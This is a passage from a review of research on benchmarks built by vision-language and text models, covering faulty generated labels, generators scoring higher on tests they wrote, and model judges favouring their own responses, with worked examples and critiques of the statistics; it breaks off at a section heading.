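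A VLM then writes the question from the description, without seeing the picture, so the answer is reliable only if the picture matches the description. The pipeline checks the match with simple questions, such as whether the image contains a wooden chair. Easy pictures must pass every check, while medium and hard ones need to pass only 80%. The question writer receives a list of the faults these checks find, but it cannot account for any they miss.

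Unlike LiveXiv, Bao and colleagues also counter blind guessing by keeping the question and making its wrong options more tempting. They tell a VLM that the correct option is wrong and ask it for a better one, which becomes a distractor. On the set where they tested this step, models that weren't shown the image had mostly scored between 40% and 60%, and the step lowered all of their scores.

A tempting distractor may also be a defensible answer. One hard question is how many times longer a leaping blue whale is than a nearby sailboat, and the options include "two to three", "approximately 3–4" and "approximately 4–5". Flux generated both the whale and the boat, so neither has a true length to look up, and a person would have to estimate the ratio from a whale that is partly under water.

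Five evaluators, three undergraduates and two PhD students, judged whether each question and answer fitted the picture and whether only one answer was correct. The majority decided. The table shows the share they accepted, along with the average accuracy of three of the nine tested models:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers accepted by people | 95.20% | 88.13% | 84.55% |
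| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.93% | 49.86% | 37.63% |
| Qwen2-VL | 63.17% | 47.77% | 37.25% |
| GPT-4o | 65.32% | 47.99% | 35.65% |

The share of faulty items rises from 4.8% at the easy level to 15.45% at the hard level, so the test exaggerates how much worse models are at hard tasks. The exaggeration is fairly small here. If Claude never matched a faulty reference answer, its accuracy on the sound items would fall from about 71% to 45%, a drop of about 27 points, compared with 30 in the published scores.

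The ranking of the best models is less reliable. On hard items, the top four are within two points of each other, and more than 15% of the items are faulty. A few reference answers that happen to suit one model could determine which model ranks first.

Faulty labels also matter more as models improve. A much stronger model that answered 95% of the sound hard items correctly and matched none of the faulty labels would score about 80%. Nearly four fifths of its apparent mistakes would come from faulty labels, so most of them would not show researchers what the model still can't do.

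The nine models averaged 20.8% on hard spatial questions, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Bao and colleagues treat scores below that rate as a sign that the test is challenging. Distractors designed to fool models would lower scores this far, but so would wrong reference answers.

### Bringing people back

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChineseSimpleVQA*, used GPT-4o to write the questions and answers, check them and mark the responses, but they also employed 23 human annotators. Their test measures factual knowledge in Chinese. Each image comes with two questions, such as what the object is (a chestnut) and which family it belongs to. GPT-4o drafted the factual questions from encyclopedia text that accompanied the image, so it did not have to rely on its own knowledge. The set shrank at every stage:

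| Stage | Images left |
|---|---|
| Images collected with their texts | 6,546 |
| After GPT-4o's automatic checks | 5,009 |
| After removal of questions that four strong models all answered correctly | 3,058 |
| After human verification and a security review | 2,411 |
| After a final selection by experts | 1,100 |

Removing easy questions probably raised the share of labels that were wrong. Four strong models will rarely all match a wrong reference, so nearly all the wrong references would remain after a step that removed 39% of the images. The error rate could have risen by a factor of about 1.6. The annotators started work after this step, so they had fewer items to check but probably more errors in each hundred.

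The annotators used search engines to verify the answers, rewrote weak questions and replaced unsuitable images. An outside source can show that a chestnut belongs to the beech family even if every model gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues then compared the annotators' results with GPT-4o's and kept only the pairs on which the two fully agreed. This guards against careless annotation, but it can also remove questions that people got right and GPT-4o got wrong.

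GPT-4o answered 59.1% of the factual questions on the resulting test correctly, behind five other models. OpenAI's o1-preview led with 68.8%. The ranking stayed the same when Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as judge. This is good evidence that the marking is reliable, but it doesn't test the reference answers, because all three judges used the same ones.

*Knowing What Not to Answer* (Kim, Jang and Kim, September 2026) combines several of these precautions. It tests whether a VLM can answer the valid part of a request and decline or correct the rest. For example, the VLM might be asked for the shape of a spice jar and the brand on its label when the label is too far away to read. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash each wrote half of the items, to reduce the influence of any one generator. Automatic filters checked that each item fitted its category and the image, and that the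 answer fitted the question. Crowd workers then verified every item in the test set, which covers 1,500 images, but the training items went through only the automatic filters.

In LiveXiv, by contrast, one model wrote all the questions in the first version, and people checked only a sample of the finished test. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash also take the test they wrote, and they have the two highest averages on the mixed requests under default settings. Generator self-bias is a possible explanation.

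The spice jar also shows the limits of a second model's agreement. When two models agree, the answer is less likely to contain a slip such as an addition error or a misread axis, because a different model will often not repeat it. But if neither model can make out small print, both will mark a legible label as unreadable, and a better model that reads the brand will lose the point. Agreement also does not rule out a second correct answer that neither model considered. A person who can read the jar would catch the mistake about the label, provided that the image is shown at full size.

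Across 640 responses, Kim and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with people on 94.8% of decisions and with Gemini-2.5-Flash on 95.2%. The comparison with people was still necessary because two models can make the same mistakes.

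## Experiments on models that sit tests they wrote

GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote the mixed requests in *Knowing What Not to Answer*, and they also lead on them. To tell whether writing the requests gave them that lead, a researcher would have to see how the two models rank on a test that someone else wrote. The most thorough experiments of this kind used only text.

### Measuring the advantage

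Raw scores are a poor guide, because a model that writes easy questions raises every model's score. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. They define generator self-bias as this relative score on the model's own test minus the same quantity on a human-made test:

B(M) = a(M, own test)/ā(own test) − a(M, human test)/ā(human test),

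where a is the accuracy of model M and ā is the average accuracy of the reference models. Suppose M scores 66% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, which gives a relative score of 1.10. If M and the reference models all score 55% on the human-made test, M's relative score there is 1.00 and its self-bias is 0.10.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote two text-only tests, one of mathematics and one of language understanding. All seven then took every test. Two established human-made benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro, served as comparisons. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test with an average score of 60%, this corresponds to about 6 and 3.5 percentage points, respectively.

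The result depends on the human-made test being fair to every model. If MATH has leaked into a model's training data, the model's relative score on MATH is too high and its self-bias looks smaller than it is. Yuan and colleagues found signs of such contamination in several of the seven models.

The formula also does not detect mistakes that all the models share. If no model can see the fourth pedestrian behind the van, they all match the wrong reference answer, and none gains an advantage over the others. The measured self-bias can therefore be zero even when many of the test's labels are wrong.

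### Questions, wording and labels

A model might do well on its own test because it chose subjects it is good at, because it phrased the questions in a familiar way, or because it repeats the mistakes in its own answer key. Yuan and colleagues isolate each possibility by giving the model only one part of the job:

| Source of bias | Questions | Labels | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
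| Language style | Human-made, reworded by the model | Human | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Question domain | Written by the model, reworded by o3-mini | o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels | Human-made | The model | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Each figure is the model's relative score on the altered test minus its relative score on the original human-made test. For the second row, people should have reworded and labelled the questions, but that was too much work across so many settings, so OpenAI's o3-mini did it instead. If o3-mini makes the same mistakes as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two of the seven models, those mistakes will appear as a domain advantage for those two models.

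Wrong labels make up about 67% of the sum of the three bias components in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These percentages are only a rough guide because the components must overlap, since they add up to more than the bias itself (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics). Still, the label component is more than three times as large as either of the others in mathematics and about seven times as large in language understanding.

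### How a wrong label becomes a point

Suppose a model writes 1,000 items and mislabels 100 of them. It gets 810 of the other 900 right, and so does a second model of equal ability. On the 100 mislabelled items, the first model repeats its own wrong answer 70 times, while the second gives that answer 30 times. These answers match the answer key, so they count as correct. The first model therefore scores 88% (880 items) and the second scores 84% (840 items).

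Correcting the labels could put the rival ahead of the model. The model answered at least 70 of the 100 mislabelled items wrongly, so it can have at most 30 right, while the rival can have up to 70. If both were right wherever they did not match the bad label, the corrected scores would be 84% for the model and 88% for the rival. This would not show that the rival is better in general, because the mislabelled items are ones that the model finds hard. A test written by the rival would contain items that the rival finds hard.

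Yuan and colleagues also prove that labelling one's own test pays on average. For a given question, let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y. The chance that it matches a label it produced itself is Σ pᵢ(y)², and the chance that it matches model j's label is Σ pᵢ(y)pⱼ(y). For T models, the average match with one's own label exceeds the average match with a label from a randomly chosen model by

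(1/2T²) ΣᵢΣⱼΣᵧ (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))².

A sum of squares can't be negative. It is zero only if all the models answer in the same way, and it grows as their habits diverge. The formula doesn't include the right answer, so the proof is only about agreement.

The advantage also holds only on average, and a particular model can score lower on a test it labelled itself than on one labelled by another model. For example, when asked how many pedestrians are in a photograph, model A might say three 90% of the time and four 10% of the time, while model B says three 60% of the time and four 40%. A would match its own label 82% of the time, but B would match A's label more often (58%) than its own (52%). Models that answer consistently gain most from being marked against their own answers, whether or not those answers are right.

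### Remedies that use several generators

The remedies in *SILENCER* all rely on models having different weaknesses. To even out the subjects, each generator merges the topics and other attributes proposed by all the generators into one list before it writes. A randomly chosen generator then rewords each question. Every generator answers every question, and the one that wrote the question reads all the answers and their reasoning before it chooses the final label.

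The last step pools the tests and gives some more weight than others. The procedure starts with equal weights and computes each model's average score across the tests. It then correlates the scores on each test with those averages, uses the correlations as new weights, and repeats until the weights settle. A test that ranks the models very differently from the other tests contributes few items.

With a larger set of reference models than in the first experiment, average self-bias fell as follows:

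| | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Shared topics, rewording and label calibration | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| The same, with the tests pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| The same, with weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Averaged across these three tasks and two methods of writing questions, the correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-made ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The full procedure used about 30% more tokens.

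Pooling items from several generators accounts for most of the reduction in self-bias, and much of its effect is dilution. When three generators contribute equally, each has written only a third of the test, so a self-bias of 0.100 should shrink to about 0.033. The measured value was 0.031. With seven generators it was 0.008, somewhat below the 0.014 that dilution alone would give.

Label calibration on its own reduced self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.111, less than the size of the label problem would suggest. The share of labels that o3-mini judged correct rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, so most of the wrong labels remained even after the model that wrote them had seen six other models' answers. This is a reason to focus human effort on the labels first in an image test.

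Pooling also disadvantages models that wrote none of the test. Suppose two models each write half of a test and each has a self-bias of 0.10 on its own half. Each keeps an advantage of about 0.05 over the whole test, while a third model has none. The even split between GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash in *Knowing What Not to Answer* may make the comparison between those two fairer without helping the other models as much. The weights add another risk because they are based on agreement with the pool as a measure of quality. If one generator reads images better than the rest, its test's ranking of the models may differ for good reason, and the test may lose weight because of that difference.

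### When every model ranks itself first

Self-bias can arise without an answer key. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, again with text alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 passages per language. All three translated every passage, and the model that had written it scored the translations from 1 to 6 without comparing them with a reference translation. Xu and colleagues converted the scores into ranks, with these averages (lower is better):

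| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own test, and Claude came last on the other two models' tests. Xu and colleagues measure self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two give it, so a negative number means the model favours itself. Claude's self-bias is 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550.

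The other two models are the measure of true quality here, and they are a weaker measure than a human ranking. A model that deserved first place would look biased if the other two both ranked it too low. But three models can't all be the best, so at least two of these tests put the wrong model first.

Each model had both written the test and marked it, so the study tested the two jobs separately. In one experiment, the models only wrote the passages, and MetricX-QE, an independent translation metric, did the scoring. In the other, they only judged, and the passages came from FLORES-200, a human-written collection.

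| Job done by the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judging | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because writing and judging together produced a larger bias than writing alone for all three models. The evidence for this is mixed. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, judging alone produced a larger bias than doing both, and only for Claude was the combined bias larger than the other two added together. The judging condition also used different passages, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The first row does show that a model can gain from writing the questions even when an outside system marks the answers.

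Part of the gain arises because the models normally wrote each passage together with a reference translation, which led them towards passages they could translate. When Gemini wrote Bemba passages without translations, its MetricX error score on them was 8.49, compared with 2.73 when it wrote both. Without translations, all three models still favoured themselves in Bemba and Aymara.

The remaining bias seems to depend on how well a model writes the language. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's passages were highly repetitive, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One Aymara passage about mobile phones repeats a single word dozens of times, and Gemini's translation ends with "various other activities". The other models were more likely to carry the repetition over into English. Self-bias never exceeded 0.15 in magnitude when the models translated English passages into Bemba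 or Aymara, but for translation out of Bemba it was −0.59 for Gemini and −0.62 for Claude.

Xu and colleagues also had the models write and judge open-ended chat prompts. Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias with English and Korean prompts, but GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in both languages, much the same as with Bemba prompts, so fluency does not fully explain the bias.

Filtering for variety reduced the bias from writing the test. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most repetitive passages with the 50 that were least like the model's other passages. The bias shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and disappeared for Claude.

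These findings fit reasonably well with those of *SILENCER*, where the wording of English questions mattered little. Most image tests have instructions in English or Chinese, which the leading models write fluently, so wording is probably a minor source of bias in them. Choice of subject may matter more. A VLM that writes questions about a street scene can ask only about what it has noticed, much as Gemini wrote passages it could translate. In *AutoBench-V*, a model also invents the scene, so it has even more freedom to stick to familiar subjects.

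### Two checks on visual tests

The direct evidence from images and video is weaker, because benchmark builders checked for self-bias afterwards instead of designing experiments to measure it.

*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan et al., 2026) tests whether VLMs can tell why a character in a picture story acts as they do. In one story, a woman sitting alone at a formal dinner reaches for her phone, and a later image shows family photographs on its screen. Versions of Grok and Gemini picked out the behaviours to ask about. For the "practical" tasks, the models also wrote the answer options, such as wanting to reconnect with loved ones. For the "definition" tasks, the options are standard definitions from two psychological theories. People supplied the labels for both kinds of task.

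Of the eight models tested, Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemini-3-Flash belong to the generators' families. Together they led the other six by an average of 5.88 points on exact match, which requires a response to select exactly the options that people chose. This could be self-bias or simply greater ability. Chung and colleagues reasoned that self-bias should be stronger on the practical tasks, where the generators had written the options, and calculated

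(practical − definition) for generator-family models − (practical − definition) for the others.

The result was 0.77 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to 1.95. On a second measure, which gives credit for partly correct selections, it was −1.99. The researchers concluded that models from the generator's family were stronger in general but had no extra advantage on tasks that models in that family wrote.

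The generator-family models' overall lead is fragile because more than half of it comes from one weak competitor, Nemotron-Nano, which scored 8.4%. Without that model, they lead by only about 2.5 points in the published averages. Phi-4, which had no part in building the benchmark, has the highest exact-match score.

The comparison between tasks could also detect only a huge bias. Averaged over the two theories, Grok's published scores are about 15 points lower on practical tasks than on definition tasks, while Gemini's are about two points higher. The other six models range from 25 points lower to nine points higher. Averaging two models that differ this much shows little about the effect of being a generator, and the narrow confidence interval can't reflect this spread.

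Chung and colleagues also ran a permutation test to measure how unusual the result would be if the generator label had been assigned to other models. There are only 28 ways to choose two models out of eight. If the test covers all of them, it can reach the usual 5% threshold only when the two generator-family models have the two most favourable differences. Grok would have needed about 24 more points on the practical tasks to meet that condition.

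The comparison also cannot detect a bias that affects both kinds of task. Grok and Gemini chose the behaviours for every task. If they left out gestures they could not make out, the whole test would favour them, but the advantage would cancel out when one score was subtracted from the other. Chung and colleagues accept that some effects of this kind may remain. The human labels are a better reason for confidence than the comparison, since they remove what was by far the largest source of bias in the text experiments.

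*Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (Tsuchiya, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on rankings. Its test, EC-Bench, has 1,699 questions about videos longer than 30 minutes. Some questions ask for a list, such as the instruments people play, and others ask for a count, such as the number of yellow cards in a match. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions, answers and supporting time spans, and 14 professional annotators then corrected 60.9% of the drafts.

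Gemini 2.5 Pro came sixth of 22 models on the lists, where GPT-5 led. On the counts, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 23.74%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 (23.14%) and GPT-5 (22.70%). Tsuchiya and colleagues say that a bias towards the generator's family should have put Gemini 2.5 Pro at or near the top on both. They add that models from different families lead the individual categories.

A ranking can't show whether a model benefits from having written the test, because it doesn't show where the model would have ranked on somebody else's test. Gemini 2.5 Pro might have come sixth with such a benefit and tenth without it. On counting, an advantage of little more than one point would have been enough to lift it from third place to first, and the standard error of its score is at least one and a half points. The category results are also more favourable to Gemini than the argument implies. Tsuchiya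 and colleagues say GPT models lead in five of the six counting categories, but their published scores show GPT models leading in three and Gemini models in three.

The human corrections are again stronger evidence than the rankings. Annotators added missing instances, changed wrong totals and deleted duplicates, which should have removed many errors that Gemini would have repeated as a test-taker. But the corrections don't change which events the questions are about, so if Gemini overlooked a short scene, there may be no question on it for another model to answer better.

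### What a full table adds

Comparing every generator with every test-taker is more informative than either check. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) did this for ATAD, a text-only test in which most questions ask for the sentence or phrase that does not fit a passage. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and LLaMA-3.3-70B each wrote 700 items, and twelve models answered all four sets.

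Yoa and colleagues see no systematic favouritism in the scores, and point out that Claude-3.5-Sonnet did best on the test GPT-4o wrote. It beat GPT-4o by 0.43 points, or three items out of 700. They also introduce a Bias Index to analyse favouritism towards a model's family.

Their accuracy table allows a simpler calculation: take a generator's lead over the other three generators on its own test, and subtract its average lead over them on the tests they wrote. LLaMA, for instance, led by 3.9 points on the first drafts of its own test and by 0.8 on the others' drafts, an advantage of 3.1 points. ATAD then makes the items harder, and the calculation can be repeated for the final version:

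| Generator | Advantage on first drafts (points) | Advantage on final items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 1.1 | −2.5 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 2.3 | −2.8 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 3.1 | −1.3 |

All four models did a little better than expected on their own first drafts. With 700 items per test, an advantage of a point or two could be chance, but the fact that all four did better suggests a small self-bias. On the final items, three of the four models did worse than expected on their own tests. GPT-4o is the exception, mainly because it did unusually badly on LLaMA's final test, scoring 44.0% while the other three generators averaged 55.1%. Without that test, GPT-4o's advantage is about half a point.

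A failure screen probably explains the reversal. The model that writes the items also tries to answer them, and when it succeeds, the pipeline generates a harder version. An item normally enters the test once the model has failed it. This selects against that model and can hide or outweigh any advantage it had, so its low score does not show that the questions were neutral before the screen. If builders publish scores from before and after the screen, readers can see both effects.

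### The experiment that image tests need

Tsuchiya and colleagues recognise that ruling out generator bias would ideally require regenerating some of their questions with other models, and leave this to future work. In a full experiment on still images, several VLMs would each write items for the same set of photographs, and people would write another set of items for them. All of these VLMs would then take all the tests, along with some models that had written no items.

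Researchers need the human-written set to tell which model's test is biased. Suppose model A leads model B by four points on A's test, and B leads by three on B's test. The seven-point swing shows that at least one test is biased, but it could be either one or both. If A leads by one point on the human-written set, then A gains three points from writing the test and B gains four.

People would also have to answer every model-written item without seeing the generator's answer. The researchers could then score each model response twice, once against the generator's labels and once against the human ones. Any part of the generator's advantage on its own items that disappears with the human labels came from label errors. The rest must come from the choice of questions or their wording, and having an outside model reword the items would help separate those two. Short answers that code can mark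 would keep a judge's preferences out of the result.

Such a study would have to be fairly large. If exactly one of two models is right on 20% of the items, the gap between their scores on a 500-item test has a standard error of two points, and the change in that gap between two such tests has a standard error of 2.8 points. A three-point self-bias would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 2,000 items per test, the standard error of the change falls to 1.4 points, and a three-point bias would usually be detectable.

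## Experiments on judges that favour their own model

Code can mark short answers, but a free-form answer, such as a description of a street scene, needs a judge, and that judge may be one of the models being tested. In one experiment in *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), VLM judges scored responses from three models and tended to give their own responses higher scores. Average scores like these can't show whether a judge is favouring itself or its responses are better.

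Measuring self-preference requires a judgment of each response's quality from a source other than the judge being tested. Researchers have used people, models outside the comparison and the other judges in the same study.

### Gold judgments and weak judges

In a text-only study, *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used outside models to measure a judge's self-preference. Two models answer the same instruction, and one of them picks the better answer. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 also vote, and their majority verdict is the "gold" judgment. The judge's self-preference is the share of comparisons it awards to itself minus the share it wins under the gold judgments.

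Subtracting the gold share can reverse the apparent direction of a bias. Qwen2.5-72B judged itself the winner in 52.3% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, but its gold share was 54.5%, so it underrated itself by 2.2 points. Without the gold share, the results would suggest mild self-preference by one model or the other, because the Llama model judged Qwen the winner in only 50.0%.

The gold judges make mistakes too. They agreed with people on 74 of 100 comparisons. One model won 66% of the comparisons according to the gold judges and 63% according to people, so 54 agreements would occur by chance, and kappa is about 0.43. A self-preference of two or three points could therefore easily be an error in the gold judgments.

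Chen and colleagues found that small models favoured themselves most, with a self-preference score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for the 14B version. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, that a very weak judge cannot tell good answers from bad. Suppose the gold judges award such a model 8% of its comparisons. If it picks winners at random, it will award itself 50%, and its measured self-preference will be 42 points even though it does not favour itself.

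Their control deals with this by changing the author of the losing answer. They take the cases where the gold verdict went against the judge's own answer and replace that answer with one by another model that also lost to the same rival. If the judge votes for both losing answers equally often, it is a poor judge but not a self-preferring one. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday text instructions, using responses that Chen and colleagues had released:

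| Judge | Probability of voting for its own losing answer | Excess over other models' losing answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The relationship with size is now the reverse of what Chen and colleagues reported. The smallest model votes for the losing answer about half the time, whether that answer is its own or another model's. The largest model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them favour its own answers.

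Across 37,448 text-only comparisons modelled on four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. That average covers many small models, so the share of noise in any one reported result may differ. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B still voted for its own wrong answers 23.3 points more often than for those of other models.

### A regression on human scores

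When people supply the second opinion, there is a further complication, because a model and a person can use the same scale differently. A judge that gives nearly every response nine out of ten is not favouring itself when it gives its own response nine and people give it seven. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate general leniency from self-preference with a linear regression:

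judge's score = α + δⱼ + βⱼS + γⱼ·own + λ·family + η + error.

S is the average human score for the response and α is a constant. δⱼ measures how lenient judge j is towards all models, and βⱼ measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the response and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a related model wrote it. η allows for the quality being rated, such as completeness or factual correctness. This leaves γⱼ as the judge's self-preference and λ as its family bias, both in points on the scale. In one of the paper's illustrations, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people give two responses 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.4 to the rival's response and 0.65 to its own.

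Nine models answered 596 text-only prompts, and three trained annotators rated each response. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down, mostly for faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so a difference of 0.02 can decide which of two good models ranks higher.

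If the human scores miss real differences in quality, those differences can appear as bias in the regression. All three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.28, partly because most responses were good. Reassuringly, the main results held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from a model family they had excluded from the comparison.

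In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to hold quality constant instead of adjusting for it. Their text-only study compares only pairs of responses whose scores from two outside models differ by no more than 0.25 points out of ten, and subtracts a baseline that leaves out the judge's own responses. The two outside models differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same response, so some pairs treated as equal probably differ in quality. Among 20 models, stronger ones were not reliably less biased, which fits the pattern in the Qwen2.5 table. Asking the judge to compare one aspect of the responses at a time, instead of giving an overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

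### Twelve models score one another's captions

The largest study with images is *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026). Its method, Philautia-Eval, compares each judge's scores with those of the other judges. Twelve VLMs (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ten open models) each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. All twelve then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with ten human-written captions as references and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

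Averaging the scores over the images gives a table with a row for each caption writer and a column for each judge. The raw averages are hard to compare because some judges give far higher scores than others. With references, for example, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average of about 82 and Molmo gave 49. Some models also write better captions than others. Koyama and colleagues standardise each column to remove the differences between judges and each row to remove the differences between writers.

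Here is an invented example with three models:

| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 84 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 86 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 85 |

To standardise a column, subtract its mean from each entry and divide by its standard deviation. Judge A's scores have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 8.16, so they become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Judge B's become 0, 1.22 and −1.22, and judge C's become −1.22, 1.22 and 0. The captions by C now have the row −1.22, −1.22, 0. Its mean is −0.82, because two judges put these captions last and the third put them in the middle. Standardising the rows in the same way gives the final table:

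| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.22** | 0 | −1.22 |
| B | −1.41 | **0.71** | 0.71 |
| C | −0.71 | −0.71 | **1.41** |

The figures in bold are the self-scores, which the paper calls philautia scores. Model C has the highest because the other two judges both ranked its captions last. C itself gave B's captions a better mark than its own, and all of its marks lie within two points of each other. Model A marked its own captions ten points above B's, but its self-score is lower than C's.

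A standardised score therefore shows how much a judge favours a model relative to the other judges, not how many points the model gained. In a row of n entries, its highest possible value is √(n − 1), which occurs when one judge scores the model higher than the others do and the others all give the same score. This maximum is about 1.41 for three judges, which C reached, and √11, or about 3.32, for twelve.

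### What the self-scores show

All twelve self-scores were positive in both the table with references and the table without them. If the scores were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, only one table in 4,096 would have twelve positive scores. The scores are not fully independent, but self-preference was clearly common in this group.

InternVL2.5-8B had the highest self-score, at 3.02 with references, which is 91% of the maximum. For the score to be this high, the other eleven judges must have broadly agreed about InternVL's captions, and InternVL must have rated them higher by much more than the other judges differed from each other. The difference could still be small in points out of 100.

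One unusual judge can also distort a row. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest self-score with references, at 0.49, because LLaVA-1.5-13B gave Qwen's captions an extreme score of −3.25, which stretched the row's scale. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's self-score was 0.93.

Giving the judges human captions did not consistently reduce self-preference:

| Model | Self-score with references | Self-score without references |
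|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |

These changes are hard to interpret for the same reason the scores are. If references make the other judges agree more closely, a model's self-score can rise even when it favours itself by fewer points.

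The tables also show family bias. Four of the models (Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision) contain a language model from the Qwen series. Nine of the 12 scores they gave each other were positive. Twelve coin tosses would give nine or more heads about 7% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. However, it was the second highest among the 495 possible groups of four models.

Within the LLaVA family, LLaVA-1.5 showed the clearest bias, favouring its successors. Without references, it gave standardised scores of 1.40 to LLaVA-NeXT and 1.30 to LLaVA-OneVision. Koyama and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other, although they come from different developers and share no publicly known component.

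The study covers only single-sentence captions and doesn't extend its findings to visual question answering. Longer responses give a model more room to show a recognisable style, but a test that checks one constraint at a time gives the judge less freedom. It is unclear which difference would matter more.

### Combining judges

Koyama and colleagues propose a remedy called Pomms, which combines the scores of several VLMs. A selection procedure adds one judge at a time, and a simple statistical model fitted to 26,382 human ratings of captions sets the weight of each. The table compares versions of Pomms with GPT-4o alone. It reports agreement with people as Kendall's τ_b, a rank correlation, multiplied by 100, so 100 means that two orderings match and 0 means that they are unrelated.

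| Judge | Agreement with people on Nebula | Agreement with people on Flickr8k-Expert | Self-preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.1 | 61.5 | 1.08 |
| Pomms, two models | 56.4 | 61.5 | 1.31 |
| Pomms, three models | 56.6 | 62.7 | 0.45 |
| Pomms, five models | 56.4 | 59.0 | 0.15 |
| Pomms, seven models | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.42 |

Koyama and colleagues prefer the version of Pomms with five models because its bias is closest to zero. InternVL's bias towards its own captions was 3.03, and the five-model version reduced this to 0.34. The bias fell from 1.08 to 0.23 for GPT-4o's captions and from 2.00 to 0.67 for DeepSeek-VL2's. For LLaVA-OneVision's captions it fell from 1.83 to −0.90, which means Pomms was biased against the captions of one of its own members.

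Some of this improvement is built into the measure, because Philautia-Eval uses the judges' average as the standard of quality, and a combination of five judges will lie closer to that average than any one of them. The human ratings, which are an independent check, showed only a small benefit. The five-model version gained 0.3 points on Nebula, the set that supplied its training data, and lost 2.5 on the other set. The three-model version seems the better compromise, since it beat GPT-4o on both sets, removed more than half of the bias and needs only three scores for each caption.

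A panel of judges dilutes a preference held by one member, but not one shared by all of them. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend drawing the judges from several model families when no human scores are available. The developer's name is a poor guide to a model's family, because Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo and Eagle2 come from three organisations but all contain a Qwen language model.

### Judges that showed little favour

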